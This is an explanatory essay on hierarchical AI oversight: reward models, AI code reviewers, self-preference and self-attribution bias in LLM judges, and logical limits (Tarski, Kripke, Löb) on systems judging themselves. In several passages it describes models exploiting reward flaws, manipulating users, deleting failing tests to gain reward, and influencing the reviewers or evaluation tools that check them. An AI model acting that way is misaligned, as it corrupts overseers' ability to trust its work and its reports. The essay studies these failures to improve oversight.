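# Hierarchical AI oversight in which each level evaluates only the level below it

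## What does it mean for each level to judge only the level below?

Hierarchical oversight is a way of supervising AI systems in which each level evaluates the work of the level directly below it, and no level evaluates itself. A person might check an AI system that checks another AI system, and so on down to the system that does the actual work. The approach attracts interest because the usual way of teaching a language model how to behave relies on people to tell good work from bad, which they can't do for a growing share of what models produce.

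### Training on human judgements

Training a machine learning system requires a training signal, a measure of how well the system is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. For some tasks, a program can supply it. For example, a program can use the rules of Go to determine who won. For most useful tasks, no program can supply the signal, so people do, by demonstrating the task or judging attempts at it.

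Chatbot training relies heavily on people judging the model's attempts. A developer takes a language model already trained on a large body of text, has it write several responses to the same request, and asks human raters which they prefer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, gives two reasons for asking people to compare responses rather than write demonstrations. Rating a response is quicker and cheaper than writing one, and a comparison carries information that a single demonstration lacks.

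Raters cannot keep up with the number of attempts that training requires, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their preferences. In its usual form the reward model gives each response a score r, and the developer fits the scores so that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B comes out close to

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a wide gap means near certainty. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. By this stage, nobody is looking at most of the responses. The score is an estimate of what a rater would have said, and the rater was only estimating what is good.

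*Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a 2025 list of open problems from the AI company Anthropic, calls the reward signal used in training R and the correct one, which nobody has access to, R*. Random differences between the two make training noisier. Systematic differences are more dangerous, because a capable enough model can learn the pattern in R − R* and exploit it. Anthropic compares this to a student who is smarter than the teacher and learns to write answers that get high marks, including answers the student knows are flawed.

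In a mild and familiar version of this, reward models tend to favour long responses. Shah and colleagues suggest that raters may be rewarding informative answers, which happen to be longer, or may simply like length, especially when they are tired and the content is hard to check. The harder the content, the more room there is for such bias. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify one contract of several thousand pages. Christiano and colleagues describe tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, where no single person can take in enough to judge what an AI system did. Waiting years to see the results would make training very slow, so developers tend to pick a proxy they can measure, such as reported user satisfaction. An agent that maximizes reported satisfaction may end up manipulating the users who report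 it.

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, a term with two definitions. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines it as supervising systems that may be better than us at most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses an older definition from Amodei and colleagues (2016), which is about making good use of a limited amount of human oversight. These problems are different, because someone who can judge any one page of code may still not have time to judge a million pages.

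### Who judges the AI that judges?

The natural remedy is to have an AI system help the rater. In Shah and colleagues' contract example, a second model, trained to find flaws, points to a few lines that defeat the client's purpose, and a person can check those lines quickly. A statement of what is wrong with an output is called a critique. Critiques can be wrong too, and the rater may be unable to tell, so Shah and colleagues suggest using further AI assistance to critique the critique. The same problem can arise with that second critique and any after it, because each AI judge a developer adds is another system whose judgement somebody needs a reason to trust.

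Software companies already face this. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* described an automated reviewer, built on Anthropic's model Claude, that checks every proposed change to the company's code before the change goes in. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reported on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% of whom said their organizations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but the practice is clearly not rare.

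### Strict levels, and a ladder of three

The work happens at level 0, and the levels above it are numbered 1 to n. Each level k above 0 judges level k − 1, so level 1 judges level 0 and level 2 judges level 1. Under the rule of strict levels, no level judges itself or any level above it. The highest level, n, therefore has no judge. Adding a level above it would give level n a judge, but the new level would have none.

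The smallest interesting case has three levels. An AI code writer at the bottom proposes a change to a program. An AI code reviewer in the middle reads the change, perhaps runs it, and posts comments about bugs. A person at the top judges the reviewer by deciding which comments are right and worth acting on. Those decisions can serve as immediate approval or rejection, and can also become training data for the next version of the reviewer. Either use makes the person an overseer, which here means any person, model or combination of both whose judgement trains, approves or rejects another system.

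OpenAI runs something close to this. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a reviewer that comments on the code changes its engineers propose, whether a person or the company's Codex agent wrote them. Their account shows how much the person's limited attention shapes the level below. They want the reviewer to post comments for which this quantity is as large as possible:

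P(correct) × (cost saved) − (cost of human verification) − P(incorrect) × (cost of a false alarm).

Having a person at the top requires human verification, which takes considerable effort. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said she had several times thought a comment on her code was wrong, then found after an hour of digging that the reviewer was right.

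To keep false alarms down, Trębacz and colleagues accepted that the reviewer would miss somewhat more bugs. This exposes a gap in judging only the level directly below, because someone who reads only the reviewer's comments will see its false alarms but not the bugs it missed. To find those, the person has to read the code or wait for it to fail. Reading the code does not break the rule of strict levels, since the code is still below the person, two levels down. But a person who read all of it would not need the reviewer, so in practice the person can only spot-check the code.

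Sources disagree on whether such a system counts as scalable oversight. Trębacz presents it as "scalable oversight in practice", while *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. The disagreement is probably about the word "protocol", which researchers often reserve for formal schemes such as debates between AI systems, and not about what OpenAI has deployed.

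### Two meanings of "below"

The person is above the reviewer, and the reviewer is above the writer. The literature uses "above" in two senses and often doesn't distinguish between them.

On one reading, the overseer is more capable than the system it judges. Iterated amplification, a training scheme proposed by Christiano and colleagues, depends on this. A human expert works with several copies of the current model, and the model learns from the team's answers. If the scheme works, the team is at every point "modestly smarter" than the model on its own. The reason to trust the overseer's verdict is then that it understands the task better than the system it is judging.

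On the other reading, the overseer is higher only in authority and may well be weaker than the model it judges. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) study a chain like this, called nested scalable oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger, untrusted one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a model stronger still. Trust in the weaker model has to rest on something other than superior understanding, such as evidence that it is honest or a procedure that makes bad behaviour easier to catch than to hide.

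Engels and colleagues also list iterated amplification among methods for letting weaker systems oversee stronger ones, together with recursive reward modelling, in which models from one stage of training help people judge the models of the next. This is fair if the overseer is the unaided human, who may indeed be weaker than X, but misleading if the overseer is the human together with the helpers, since the helpers are meant to make that team stronger than X. The same scheme can therefore fall under either meaning, depending on whether the helpers count as part of the overseer.

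If the overseer is supposed to be more capable than the system below it, evaluators need to check whether that advantage is real and whether it lasts as the lower system improves. If the overseer has only authority, they should assume that the lower system could sometimes fool it, and ask how often.

OpenAI's ladder does not fit neatly under either meaning. Trębacz and colleagues state that the code writer and the code reviewer are the same underlying model given different tasks, so neither is more capable than the other. Any advantage the reviewer has comes from its task, since producing a correct change can take a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong may take one well-chosen test. The person at the top may be worse than the reviewer at finding bugs, but holds that position because the software is supposed to do what people want.

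The two laboratories' plans for layered oversight tend to favour more capable overseers. Anthropic describes "recursive oversight", which starts from an imperfect reward signal R, such as the approval of human evaluators, uses AI assistants trained on R to build a better signal R′, and repeats the process to get R″ and so on. Shah and colleagues describe "amplified oversight", which aims for the feedback a person would give if they understood all of a system's reasons for an output and could reflect without limit. They also describe "hierarchical supervision", in which a monitor that is cheap to run screens a model's outputs and passes the suspicious or unclear ones to more capable monitors. This only loosely fits the idea of each level judging the one below, because the more capable monitors re-examine the original output and need not grade the first monitor.

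### What the rule might prevent

When a system judges itself, at least three things could go wrong: the judgment could lead to a logical paradox, the judged could influence the judge, and the two could share blind spots. These problems call for different remedies.

The most abstract problem is paradox. Suppose a reviewer must judge every statement in a project, including its own verdicts, and one of those verdicts reads "this verdict is mistaken". If the verdict is right, then it is mistaken, and if it is mistaken, then it is right. A more capable reviewer couldn't resolve this, because the problem comes from the reviewer judging its own verdicts. Ranking the levels is an attempt to prevent that.

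Under strict levels, the writer gets no vote on whether the reviewer did well, but it can still influence the reviewer, who has to read what it wrote. The writer might leave a note in the code assuring the reviewer that all the tests have passed. Or, over many rounds of training, it might drift towards a style of code in which the reviewer rarely finds fault, a risk that Trębacz raises about OpenAI's own system. The same problem arises one level up. Shah and colleagues warn that a rater who receives a persuasive explanation along with the answer may come to defer to the AI assistant every time.

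Two levels can share a blind spot even if neither influences the other. If the writer uses an unsafe function because nothing in its training marked the function as unsafe, a reviewer built from the same model will probably pass it in good faith. People can acquire the blind spot too. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) points out that if AI assistance leads people to reproduce a model's errors, feedback that a human has reviewed may still reward wrong or unsafe behaviour. Strict levels don't by themselves protect against shared blind spots, because two copies of one model can occupy two levels without breaking the rule.

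Levels collapse when they should be separate but come to act as a single judge. This can happen by accident, when the levels share errors or one influences another. The code still passes two checks, but the reviewer passes whatever the writer tends to write and the person accepts whatever the reviewer passes, so the second approval adds nothing to the first.

Designers may collapse the levels deliberately because a strict hierarchy always ends in a top level that nothing else evaluates, so a flaw there can persist however well the lower levels work. Those who would merge the levels want whole-process feedback, which can reach every adaptive part of a system, including the part that receives and applies feedback. In the coding example, a person's correction could then change how the writer writes, how the reviewer reviews, and how the system interprets the next correction. Such a system has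 to judge itself, so its designers would have to deal with paradox, influence and blind spots without relying on ranked levels.

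## What goes wrong when one model judges its own work?

The simplest alternative to separate levels is to have one model do the work and then grade it. This takes little extra computation, since a model that has just written a program already has the task and the code in its context. The judge also improves whenever the author does.

Anthropic uses self-assessment to look for misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a short instruction, added after each of Claude's responses, that asks the model to assess the safety of the conversation so far. At a 1% false-alarm rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier classified as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Self-assessment also found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. So a model's judgement of its own conversations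 can be useful. But Claude is largely judging what the user is trying to do, which may be easier than judging the quality of its own work. The 78% also measures agreement with another AI judge, so it doesn't account for harm that both miss.

A model that judges its own work may favour it or miss its flaws. If its verdicts are also used to train it, the model may learn to change the standard it judges by instead of improving its work.

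### Favouring its own outputs

Researchers call a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs self-preference. A model writes words to which it assigns high probability, so its own text is familiar to it when it acts as the judge. If the judge treats familiarity as a sign of quality, it scores its own answer higher than an equally good answer in a different style. Alternatively, the model may recognize its own text and favour it for that reason. Earlier studies support both explanations, and the question is still open.

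Counting how often a judge picks its own answer doesn't measure self-preference bias, because a strong model's answers often deserve to win. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the scores a judge gives its own responses with "gold" judgements that stand in for their true quality, and counts only the difference as bias.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found a problem that this correction leaves in place. Suppose a judge got a maths problem wrong and must now choose between its own wrong answer and another model's right one. If it couldn't solve the problem, it may not be able to tell which answer is right, and if it guesses, it will often pick its own. That looks like favouritism but is only confusion. To separate the two, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from a third model, K, and asked the judge to choose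 again. For each question they calculated

Δs = s(own answer, reference) − s(K's answer, reference),

where s is the probability that the judge votes for the first answer of the pair. Only a positive average counts as self-preference.

Rerunning four earlier studies this way, with 37,448 comparisons, removed 89.6% of the measured bias on average. On one set of maths problems, the small model Llama 3.2 3B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 30.6%, slightly less than it gave other models' wrong answers. The much larger Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers 54.1%, which was 20 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers, although it had failed only 20 of the problems. Larger models tended to keep more of their bias.

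The 89.6% figure is reassuring about favouritism but not about self-judgement. A model that guesses when judging questions it answered wrongly will still pass many of its own wrong answers, even if it does not favour them.

Objective criteria don't remove self-preference either. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, then ran the tests to check. For each judge they looked only at tests the code really failed, and calculated

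(rate of wrongly passing its own code) / (average rate of wrongly passing unrelated models' code).

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5's ratio was about 20, although it was right 97% of the time overall. It rarely passed other models' failures, so even a modest rate of passing its own gave a large ratio. The ratio probably overstates favouritism, since a strong model fails mostly on hard cases, and those failures may be harder for any judge to spot. However, Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty. On a simpler benchmark, with instructions such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of those results were statistically clear.

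The newest tests mostly find smaller effects. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the experiment. Ten recent models each chose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200, repeated this 30 times, and then scored all the selections without knowing which model had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 showed the largest gap, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections among the best. The remaining preference was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale after the analysis accounted for quality and each judge's severity, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. An analysis that kept all ten judges and let the effect vary between them also found no significant self-preference. But because the judges never saw text written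 by the models, the experiment can't rule out a preference for familiar wording.

Two other results point the same way. In *The Quiet Bundling*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 reviewed code inside their makers' own coding tools and did not rate their own company's code more favourably. Anthropic has tested whether its models rate a transcript higher when told that Claude wrote it. *Section 4b*, a third party's summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the effect as less than 0.2 points out of 10 for that model and for Opus 4.6, with more favouritism in the older Haiku 4.5. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model.)

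In the story experiment, judges scored a selection about 0.4 points higher on average when Chae and colleagues told them it was "your own selection" than when they attributed the same selection to another language model. All ten judges showed this effect, and it made no difference whether the label was true. Recent models therefore seem to have only a weak preference for their own work when they judge blind, but the preference can return when they think they know who the author is.

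### Missing its own mistakes

A model can judge its own work badly even if it doesn't favour itself. Suppose the code writer misreads a request, thinks a date is in American format, and writes the program on that assumption. When asked to review the program, it will most likely misread the request in the same way and conclude that the code is correct. Asking it to write tests may not help, because the tests can contain the same mistake. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes a system called CoSPlay whose designers had to deal with this problem, as tests written by a model tended to match the faulty code it had written alongside them.

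A model can be an even worse judge of work it has just done. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared models' ratings of the same action in two positions. In the baseline, the action appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. In the other condition, it was presented as the model's own earlier output, and the user then asked for a rating. Models often rated the action as safer or more correct in the second condition, and the effect was strongest when they had actually produced it.

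The leniency was greatest where the work was bad. In the baseline, a randomly chosen working patch received a higher correctness rating than a randomly chosen broken one 99% of the time. When the model rated its code in the same response in which it wrote it, the figure fell to 89%. In one setting, where hidden instructions had led the model to write insecure code, it became five times as likely to approve that code. In the most extreme case, an AI assistant had leaked confidential documents by email. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own previous action. Giving models more room to reason did not reliably help.

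Khullar and colleagues also found that telling a model it had written something had little effect, which seems to contradict the story experiment. This may be because there is no correct choice of story ingredients, so a judge may rely on the label, whereas it can check code for errors. The two studies also used mostly different models. Either way, hiding the author's name is not enough if the model can see from the conversation that the work is its own.

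Developers often test a judge on a fixed set of examples written by people or by other models. The bias is much weaker on such examples, so a model that will judge its own work can look reliable in testing and do worse in use. Claude's misuse assessments also come directly after its own responses, so they could suffer from the same leniency. The comparison with another classifier partly checks for this.

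In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) tested what happens when a model repeatedly criticizes and revises its own answer, which might let it find mistakes it missed the first time. The study used three small models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and four kinds of task: arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. It ran 144 sequences of ten rounds. In half of them the model had only its previous answer, while in the other half it also got one outside check in round three, such as a calculation or a verified fact.

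DeVilling measured "informational change" mainly by edit distance, which is how much of the text a model altered between rounds. Without outside checks, it fell 55%, from 0.193 in the early rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. The drop was 84% for Claude 3 Haiku and 37% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models kept rewording their answers, but accuracy in arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly, so the drop in edits doesn't show that they were settling on correct answers. After the single outside check, change rose 28%, from 0.148 to 0.190, and the texts kept changing in later rounds.

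Chen and colleagues conclude that one verification step restarts progress in a stalled loop, which is probably too strong. Edit distance measures how much the text changed, not whether the answers improved, and almost any new information in the prompt would produce some change. The instructions also barred the models from adding new information except at the outside check, so stagnation without that check is less surprising. The flat accuracy is the more useful finding. It agrees with earlier work described in the survey, where models largely failed to correct their own reasoning without external feedback and sometimes made their answers worse. Self-correction still has some value when the model can check its work against explicit requirements, such as a word limit.

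### Changing the standard instead of the work

Once a model's verdicts become its training signal, the judge can change along with the work. An agent rewarded for passing tests can get the reward by fixing the bug or by deleting the test that fails. Researchers call the second option reward tampering, which means interfering with the process that produces the reward. It differs from exploiting a flaw in a fixed reward model, which leaves the standard unchanged.

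When one model is both author and judge, some of this risk comes from the mathematics of training. Let θ stand for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes answer y, and r(y) the score it gives that answer. Both depend on θ. The average score is the sum of π(y) × r(y) over all possible answers, and a small change in θ alters it by

Σ (change in π(y)) × r(y) + Σ π(y) × (change in r(y)).

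The first sum is the effect of writing different answers, which is what the developer wants. The second is the effect of grading the same answers differently. An optimizer whose only objective is to raise the average score will use both, and raising the grades may well be easier than changing the answers.

Developers can block the second route by treating the scores as fixed numbers during each round of training. Self-rewarding language models work roughly like this. The model writes several answers to a request and then, with a different prompt, scores them. Training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely, and the updated model does both jobs in the next round. Developers hope it will improve at both. But the same weights do both jobs, so training the model to write also changes how it judges, and no outside check shows whether its judging has improved. The danger is a gradual shift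 in which kinds of answers the model scores higher. Raising every score equally would do little harm, since training depends on how the answers' scores compare.

Meta-rewarding adds a third role, in which the model compares its own verdicts and training makes the better ones more likely. It does this because a self-rewarding model can improve only as far as its judging allows. If the model is better at recognizing good verdicts than at producing them, it can learn from these comparisons. But the extra role can't supply knowledge that the model lacks in all three roles. Progress should stall once the model can no longer tell its better answers from its worse ones, because its choices then carry no useful information. If its mistakes are consistent, further training will reinforce them.

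Later work on such loops has found both gains and failures. The successes that Chen and colleagues describe include Self-Verified Distillation, in which a model started with only unanswered questions, filtered its own solutions by checking them, and improved at maths, science and coding. But they also describe work by Tan and colleagues showing that when rewards depend on a model's confidence, training over-rewards mistakes the model is sure about. Self-judgement is least likely to catch these mistakes.

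Training can also collapse when the model doesn't judge its own work. In another study from the survey, by Lin, a model learning to code was rewarded according to an objective check on its code. The number of problems it solved on the first attempt rose and then fell sharply, sometimes almost to zero, within a single training run. A self-rewarding run that collapses in the same way might therefore have a corrupted judge or just unstable training.

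Outside training experiments, developers now use models to work on the tests that evaluate those same models. Anthropic reports in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card that it used the model extensively to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledges that a misaligned model could influence the systems meant to measure its capabilities. Anthropic judged the risk small for Opus 4.6 because the training methods were unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals and the company had found no evidence of them.

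*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic admits this circularity without resolving it. The criticism seems fair for the second reason, since a lack of evidence is less reassuring if the model helped maintain the tools used to look for it. The argument from training methods doesn't have that weakness. Neither reason addresses ordinary mistakes, though. A model could accidentally introduce a bug that inflates its scores, and Anthropic itself warns that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

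OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* similarly reports that the team used early versions of the model to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose its test results and evaluations. The company called the model "instrumental in creating itself", and some headlines went further. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) dismissed "Codex built itself" as an overstatement, noting that other software companies use AI for similar jobs. Neither developer reports that a model changed a test in its own favour, but both accounts show that the models had the opportunity to do so.

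### Would a separate judge help?

Using a different model as the judge would in principle eliminate self-preference, because the judge would not be evaluating its own work. The two models should preferably be unrelated, since Pombal and colleagues found that judges also favour models from their own family. They also found that a majority vote among five judges from different families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it, which makes sense because each model still voted on its own work.

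How to reduce missed mistakes depends on their cause. If the model is lenient because it has just done the work, having it judge the work in a new conversation should remove much of the problem. If it lacks the knowledge to see the mistake, a new conversation won't help, and a different model will help only if it has that knowledge. Where possible, it is better to use a check that doesn't rely on a model's opinion, such as running the code or using a proof checker.

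Separating the judge from the author matters most for preventing the author from changing the standard it is judged by. If training the author can't alter the judge's weights, and the author can't edit the tests or the recorded scores, it can't raise its score that way, though it can still learn to exploit the judge's flaws. A developer who appoints an independent judge but lets the author debug the judge's software has undone some of the separation.

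## Does ranking the levels remove the paradoxes of self-reference?

The verdict "this verdict is mistaken" is a version of the liar paradox. The usual example is the sentence "This sentence is not true", which is true exactly when it isn't. Calling it neither true nor false doesn't help, because a sentence that is neither is still not true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) explains that in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction, so the paradox affects more than this one sentence.

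### Tarski's hierarchy

In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski blocked the paradox by separating languages into levels. The lowest language, L₀, can describe the world but has no word for "true". A richer language, L₁, contains all of L₀ and adds a predicate, true₀, for the sentences of L₀. For every such sentence A,

"A" is true₀ if and only if A.

So "snow is white" is true₀ exactly when snow is white. L₂ then adds true₁ for the sentences of L₁, and so on upwards.

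The closest thing to a liar sentence in L₁ is "This sentence is not true₀". It contains the word true₀, so it is not a sentence of L₀, and true₀ applies only to sentences of L₀. The sentence is therefore not true₀, as it states, and no contradiction follows. Calling it true requires true₁, which belongs to the next language up.

Tarski proved that a classical language able to describe its own sentences cannot contain its own truth predicate. Assessing the truth of everything in such a language therefore requires resources that the language lacks. Kripke (1975) stresses in *Outline of a Theory of Truth* that this is not a general ban on self-reference.

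The same scheme applies to judges. The program is at level 0, "this change has a bug" is a verdict at level 1, and "that bug report is mistaken" is a verdict at level 2. If verdicts can only be about lower levels, nobody can issue "this verdict is mistaken" as a verdict that refers to itself, so strict levels work for the narrow purpose of preventing this paradox.

Ranking the levels prevents these paradoxes partly because the hierarchy has a lowest level. The philosopher Stephen Yablo described an endless list in which every sentence is "All the later sentences in this list are untrue". Suppose one of them is true. Then all the later ones are untrue, including the next. But the next one claims only that the sentences after it are untrue, and they are, so it is also true, which is a contradiction. Hence none of the sentences can be true. But if none is true, then all the sentences after the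 first are untrue, which makes the first one true. Philosophers dispute whether the list contains hidden self-reference, but each sentence refers only to later ones, and the contradiction still appears. A real hierarchy of judges avoids this because it ends in a piece of work, such as a program that either crashes or runs.

The hierarchy also makes some claims about all levels impossible to state. Its defenders have to exclude a predicate meaning "true at some level", because it would bring back the liar paradox in the form "This sentence is not true at any level". In a ladder of judges, a verdict at level k can cover only the levels up to k − 1. No level can therefore issue the verdict that a customer would probably most want, which is that every verdict in the project, at every level, is correct.

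### Two judges who assess each other

Kripke's main objection is that a fixed ranking also forbids harmless statements. His example comes from Watergate, the scandal that ended Richard Nixon's presidency. Suppose John Dean, Nixon's former lawyer, asserts that everything Nixon has said about Watergate is false, and Nixon asserts the same about Dean. Each means to include the other's assertion. But an assertion can only be about assertions on lower levels, so under any ranking at least one of the men can't say what he means.

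Yet we can often work out who is right. Suppose at least one of Dean's other statements about Watergate is true. Then Nixon's sweeping claim is false, whether or not Dean's is true. If everything else Nixon said about Watergate was false too, Dean's sweeping claim is true. We had to settle Nixon's claim before Dean's, but with other facts we would have to start with Dean's. The right order depends on what the two men have said, so nobody can fix it in advance.

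Two AI code reviewers who rate each other can end up in the same position. Reviewer A concludes that all of B's comments on a change are wrong, and B concludes the same about A's. Suppose A has also reported a crash, and running the program reproduces it. B's conclusion is then wrong, and if tests refute all of B's other comments, A's conclusion is right. Strict levels would have forbidden at least one of these conclusions, although each is clearly right or wrong.

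Mutual review doesn't always settle who is right. If A and B each post only the comment that the other's comment is wrong, either could be right, and nothing decides between them. If A's only comment is "B's comment is right" and B's only comment is "A's comment is wrong", the result is a contradiction. If A is right, then B is right, so A is wrong. If A is wrong, then B is wrong, so A is right. Neither comment looks defective on its own. Kripke calls statements of this kind "risky" because whether they lead to paradox can depend on what other people have said, which means that inspecting the wording can't screen out the paradoxical cases.

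Kripke's own proposal keeps a single truth predicate and fills it in by stages. It first settles statements that don't mention truth, then those whose truth follows from the first batch, and so on. Statements keep the truth values they get. Eventually the process reaches a fixed point, where another round settles nothing new. Kripke calls the statements that get a value "grounded", and the liar sentence is not one of them. In the code example, running the program settles A's crash report, which settles B's conclusion. B's conclusion and the tests of B's other comments then settle A's conclusion.

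A software project could copy this by leaving a verdict pending until its support traces back to something other than a verdict, such as a test result. This rule would be useful to designers who want to merge the levels, but it doesn't entirely remove the need for a higher level. Within Kripke's language, nobody can truly assert that the liar sentence is not true, because that assertion is the liar sentence. We have to step outside the language to describe the sentence's status.

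### What a theory can prove about itself

If a judge works by formal proof, a further limit applies. A theory T is a set of axioms with rules for drawing conclusions, and T ⊢ φ means that the statement φ follows from those axioms. Kurt Gödel showed how to encode proofs as numbers, so a theory of arithmetic can also express facts about proofs. □φ stands for the statement "T proves φ", and ⊥ stands for a contradiction. The statement that T is consistent, Con(T), is ¬□⊥.

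Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to any consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. For every such theory,

T ⊬ Con(T).

If the theory is consistent, it cannot prove that it is free of contradictions, whereas an inconsistent theory can because it proves everything. So if a theory of this kind proves its own consistency, that is a reason to reject it.

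Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, extends this from consistency to reliability:

if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The formula □φ → φ means "if the theory T proves φ, then φ is true". Löb's theorem shows that T can prove this formula only when it also proves φ, though we might expect a sensible theory to prove the formula for every φ. A theory that did so would prove every statement, including false ones.

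The proof uses Gödel's theorem. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add the axiom ¬φ to T. The enlarged theory proves ¬□φ, which means that T does not prove φ. This is equivalent to the claim that T remains consistent when we add ¬φ, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must therefore be inconsistent. Since adding ¬φ to T produces a contradiction only if T proves φ, T proves φ.

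Two theories can't get round this by proving each other consistent. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, explain why consistent theories can't form a circle in which each proves the next one consistent. Suppose T proves that U is consistent, and U proves that T is. If T contained a contradiction, U could verify the proof of it, which would contradict U's own proof that T is consistent. T can carry out this reasoning too. Since T also proves that U is consistent, it can conclude that T is consistent, which Gödel's theorem forbids. No facts can resolve this mutual assessment, whereas the right facts could resolve Nixon and Dean's.

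Ranking does help. Let T₀ be the standard axioms of arithmetic. T₁ adds to T₀, for every sentence φ, the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ". T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. Each theory Tₖ₊₁ proves that Tₖ is sound, meaning that everything Tₖ proves is true, but no theory proves this about itself. This is a logical version of strict levels in which the higher level is always stronger. In any finite sequence, the highest theory has no theory above it to prove it sound, just as the highest judge has no judge above it to evaluate it.

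### Agents that approve their successors

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff encountered this hierarchy in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They asked whether an AI agent could rationally build a successor with the same design, which could build another, and so on, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

Their basic agent takes an action b only if it can prove, in its theory T, that b achieves its goal G:

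T ⊢ b → G.

Suppose it considers building a successor that follows the same rule but uses a theory T′. The agent can't list the successor's future actions, and there would be little point in building a cleverer successor if it could. It therefore needs a general guarantee that, for every action b,

if T′ proves b → G, then b → G.

If T′ is the same theory as T, Löb's theorem applies. T can prove the guarantee only if it already proves that every possible action achieves the goal, including actions that obviously prevent it. So an agent with a sound theory can't approve an exact copy of itself in this way, even if the copy would behave perfectly.

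An agent can approve a successor one step down the ladder. An agent using T₃ can approve one using T₂, which can approve one using T₁, which can approve one using T₀. The T₀ agent cannot approve another that uses T₀. In general, an agent that starts with Tₙ gets n generations of approved successors. Each successor is weaker only in its axioms, so it can be faster and more inventive than its parent. The result is still awkward for self-improvement, because each generation can justify less than the one before.

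The limit remains even if an agent starts from a theory above all the finite steps. Such an agent could approve a successor at step one million, but it has to choose some finite step, and only finitely many successors can follow from there. *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) proves a general result of this kind. For a particular strong form of soundness, no endless descending sequence of sound theories exists, so every such theory has a rank.

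Löb's theorem doesn't stop a parent agent from checking its successor's actions one at a time. If the successor provides a proof that an action achieves the goal, a parent with the same theory can check the proof and accept the conclusion. The theorem becomes an obstacle when the parent has to approve all the successor's future proofs without seeing them. In the code example, the person at the top can verify each comment without deciding that the reviewer is reliable in general, but doing so takes the time that the reviewer was meant to save.

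Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe ways to keep the sequence of successors going. One uses an infinite list of theories in which each proves the next one sound, with an exception. Łełyk and Walsh present a version of this technique, which they credit to Albert Visser. Theory n proves theory n + 1 sound unless one of the numbers up to n encodes a proof that standard set theory is contradictory. If one does, theory n reduces to basic arithmetic. Assuming that set theory is consistent, the exception never applies, but including it keeps the theories consistent. However, each theory also proves the false statement that set theory contains a contradiction. An agent built on such a theory could approve successors forever, but only by relying on that false statement.

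Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other main approach, parametric polymorphism, gives the theory a counter κ that stands for an unspecified number. The parent relies on its successor's conclusions with κ reduced by one. Because κ has no fixed value, parent and successor can use the same theory. This seems to hide the countdown without ending it, since the guarantee still weakens by one step per generation. They acknowledge that their methods only partly solve the underlying puzzle and call their extension to agents that weigh probabilities very crude. Most real decisions need that extension, because an agent can seldom prove that an action will achieve its goal.

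Whether trust has to run out also depends on how much trust an agent needs. Łełyk and Walsh describe an older theorem showing that a computer can generate an endless list of sound theories, each proving that the next is consistent. Consistency is enough for some purposes, such as trusting a proof of the rule "the system never performs a forbidden action" when any violation would show up in a finite check. If the rule were false, the theory could confirm the violation, so a consistent theory could not prove the rule. For a goal of this form, an endless line of successors is possible in principle.

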